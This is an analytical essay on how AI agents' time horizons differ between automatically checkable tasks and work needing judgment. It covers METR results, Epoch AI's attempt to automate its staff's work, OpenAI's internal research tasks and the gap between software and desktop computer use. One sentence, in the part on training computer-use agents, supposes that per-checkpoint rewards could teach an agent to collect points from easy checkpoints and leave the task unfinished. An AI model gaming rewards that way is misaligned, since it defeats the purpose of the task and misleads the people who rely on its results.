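An earlier METR evaluation found a similar contrast within a single model. In June, Claude Mythos 5 did well on hard software tasks, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In a checkable task, the person who writes the scoring program has already chosen the measure of success.

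These results are too few to support a separate time horizon for judgment. Faisal reports that METR considers the number of judgment tasks too small to predict how fast models will improve on them. The change in METR's rating over the past year still suggests that models are getting better at judgment. Some of that improvement may have carried over from training on code and mathematics, or companies may have trained directly on human ratings. The difference matters a lot because human ratings are much harder to scale up than automated checks.

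### Grading the whole piece of work

Automated checks usually cover only part of what makes work usable. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, poorly documented or difficult to change later. When METR graded the work as a whole, agents' performance fell substantially. METR gives this as one reason why a long time horizon does not mean that AI can automate a job.

Stricter grading can shorten a horizon considerably. Suppose an agent has a 27-hour horizon under automatic grading and a slope of 0.6. If reviewers reject a fifth of the solutions that pass, the agent needs a 62.5% pass rate to produce acceptable work half the time, and its horizon falls to 15 hours. If they reject a third, it falls to less than eight. If they reject half at every task length, the agent never reaches 50% and so has no 50% horizon.

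Epoch AI used this kind of grading to test AI models on its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes regular tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. Graders applied the standards that Epoch AI expects of its employees, and a score of 100% would mean the organisation could safely automate the task. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The newer models that Hong tested in November did not meet the standard either.

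The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even with many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a staff designer made a simple one. Models could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into runnable experiments.

Checkable evidence helps an agent only if the agent interprets it correctly. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The missing answers were easy to count, but the agent misunderstood their cause and reported them as an important finding about the models' abilities. This failure had little to do with subjective judgment.

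The test also gets harder as models improve, because Epoch AI removes tasks the models can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that step. The 65% score therefore covers only the staff work that remains.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform on work that the company's researchers actually give them. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Taking three hours as the typical length and 0.6 as the slope gives these rough horizons:

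March: 3 hours × 2^(ln(0.23 / 0.77) / 0.6) ≈ 45 minutes

October: 3 hours × 2^(ln(0.46 / 0.54) / 0.6) ≈ 2.5 hours

The October horizon is about one-eleventh of the 27 hours METR measured on checkable tasks. But this horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. Progress on real research work may therefore be nearly as fast as progress on benchmarks, though it starts from a much lower level. Some of the rise may also come from researchers learning which tasks to give an agent.

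Besides poor checkability, the lower level could reflect how well the people being timed know the code. METR times people who are new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same code. If OpenAI's two to four hours refer to researchers who already know the company's code, that difference alone could explain the whole 11-fold gap.

Comparing different kinds of work inside OpenAI reduces this problem. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. If the tasks were similar in length, those rates imply a 16-fold difference in time horizon. That is not much smaller than the 25-fold gap between software and computer use, even though neither monitoring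 training runs nor coding for inference depends on operating a desktop.

Checkability does not explain this difference well, because the harder of the two jobs is probably the easier one to check. Although some requirements of inference code are harder to test, such as working reliably under heavy traffic and alongside other systems, a program can test whether the code gives the right answers and how fast it runs. Deciding whether a training run is healthy seems to require more judgment. The amount of knowledge and the number of connected parts in a task must therefore matter as well.

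Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks tend to leave out the messier parts of real work because researchers can score only clear-cut tasks mechanically. Naam finds that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

These ratios are larger than the 11-fold gap at 50% reliability, partly because success falls less steeply with length on the internal tasks. When success falls slowly, tasks have to be much shorter for an agent to complete them more reliably. Faulty tasks can widen the gap further. If a tenth of the internal tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.4, that would cut its measured 80% horizon by more than two thirds.

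Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these compare the companies' data with an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is about as long as METR's best 50% horizon in November, and METR's measurements imply an 80% horizon of only a few hours, so the smaller ratios are more credible. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This slow growth, together with the doubling of success on two- to four-hour tasks since March, suggests that agents are learning to sometimes finish longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

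### Programs can mark desktop tasks too

Programs have scored the tasks in OSWorld and WebArena from the start. Yet in March 2025, computer-use horizons were still about 50 times shorter than those in software, and OSWorld scores have risen quickly since. Because the tasks were checkable throughout, a difference in whether programs can check results cannot explain the gap between the two fields.

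A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible: developers could have trained computer-use agents the same way but found it harder. One obstacle is the supply of tasks. Many software projects already come with tests, whereas a desktop task needs a virtual machine, suitable files and accounts, and its own checking program. *OSWorld 2.0* needed 31 hosted websites for only 108 tasks. AI companies may have much larger private collections of tasks, but they still have to build them.

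Desktop attempts also take longer. At the speeds measured in *OpenComputer*, a machine could run more than four command-line attempts in the time one screen attempt takes. Long workflows are even more expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt on *OSWorld 2.0*, and at that rate eight attempts at each of 1,000 such tasks would cost $576,000. A large AI company can afford this, and running its own model would cost it less, so the expense probably slowed training rather than prevented it. The problem is worse for robots, because people often have to reset the scene by hand.

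The early computer-use agents also had very short horizons, which made long tasks inefficient for training. With a two-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, an agent would finish about 3% of 96-minute tasks. If it made attempts in sets of eight, only a quarter of the sets would contain both a success and a failure. Rewarding each checkpoint would provide far more information, since even two failed attempts usually pass different numbers of checkpoints. But it could teach an agent to collect points from easy checkpoints and leave the task unfinished.

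Companies may simply have started working on computer use later. Epoch AI says they explicitly targeted programming and mathematics. If computer use received less attention until recently, it should catch up as investment increases. The gap has narrowed from about 50-fold to between 17- and 25-fold, which fits this prediction but does not confirm it, because more accurate clicking and stronger general reasoning would also have narrowed the gap.

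Evidence from training in simulated environments is still thin. *CUA-Universe* reported a gain from adding a command line, which measures the value of the extra interface rather than the training. A better experiment would train two copies of one model, one on software tasks and the other on desktop tasks of similar difficulty, with the same number of graded attempts, then compare how much each improved. If the gains were similar, the supply and cost of training tasks would be a good explanation for the gap. If the desktop copy improved much less, something else about computer use must be holding agents back.

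One possible explanation is the feedback an agent gets while it works. A software agent can write its own tests, run them and fix what fails, even if the final scoring program is hidden. An agent filing an expense claim has no such test. The benchmark's scoring program can detect a missing receipt, but the agent doesn't get the result until the task is over. Developers can therefore check some results during training that the agent can't check while it works.

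Better training could teach an agent to reread the rules and check its claim against them before submitting it. Changing the software would be more direct. An expense system that rejected claims with missing receipts would give the agent an error message, much as a failing test does for a programmer. The system could not determine whether an unusual purchase was justified, so the agent would still have to use judgment or ask someone.
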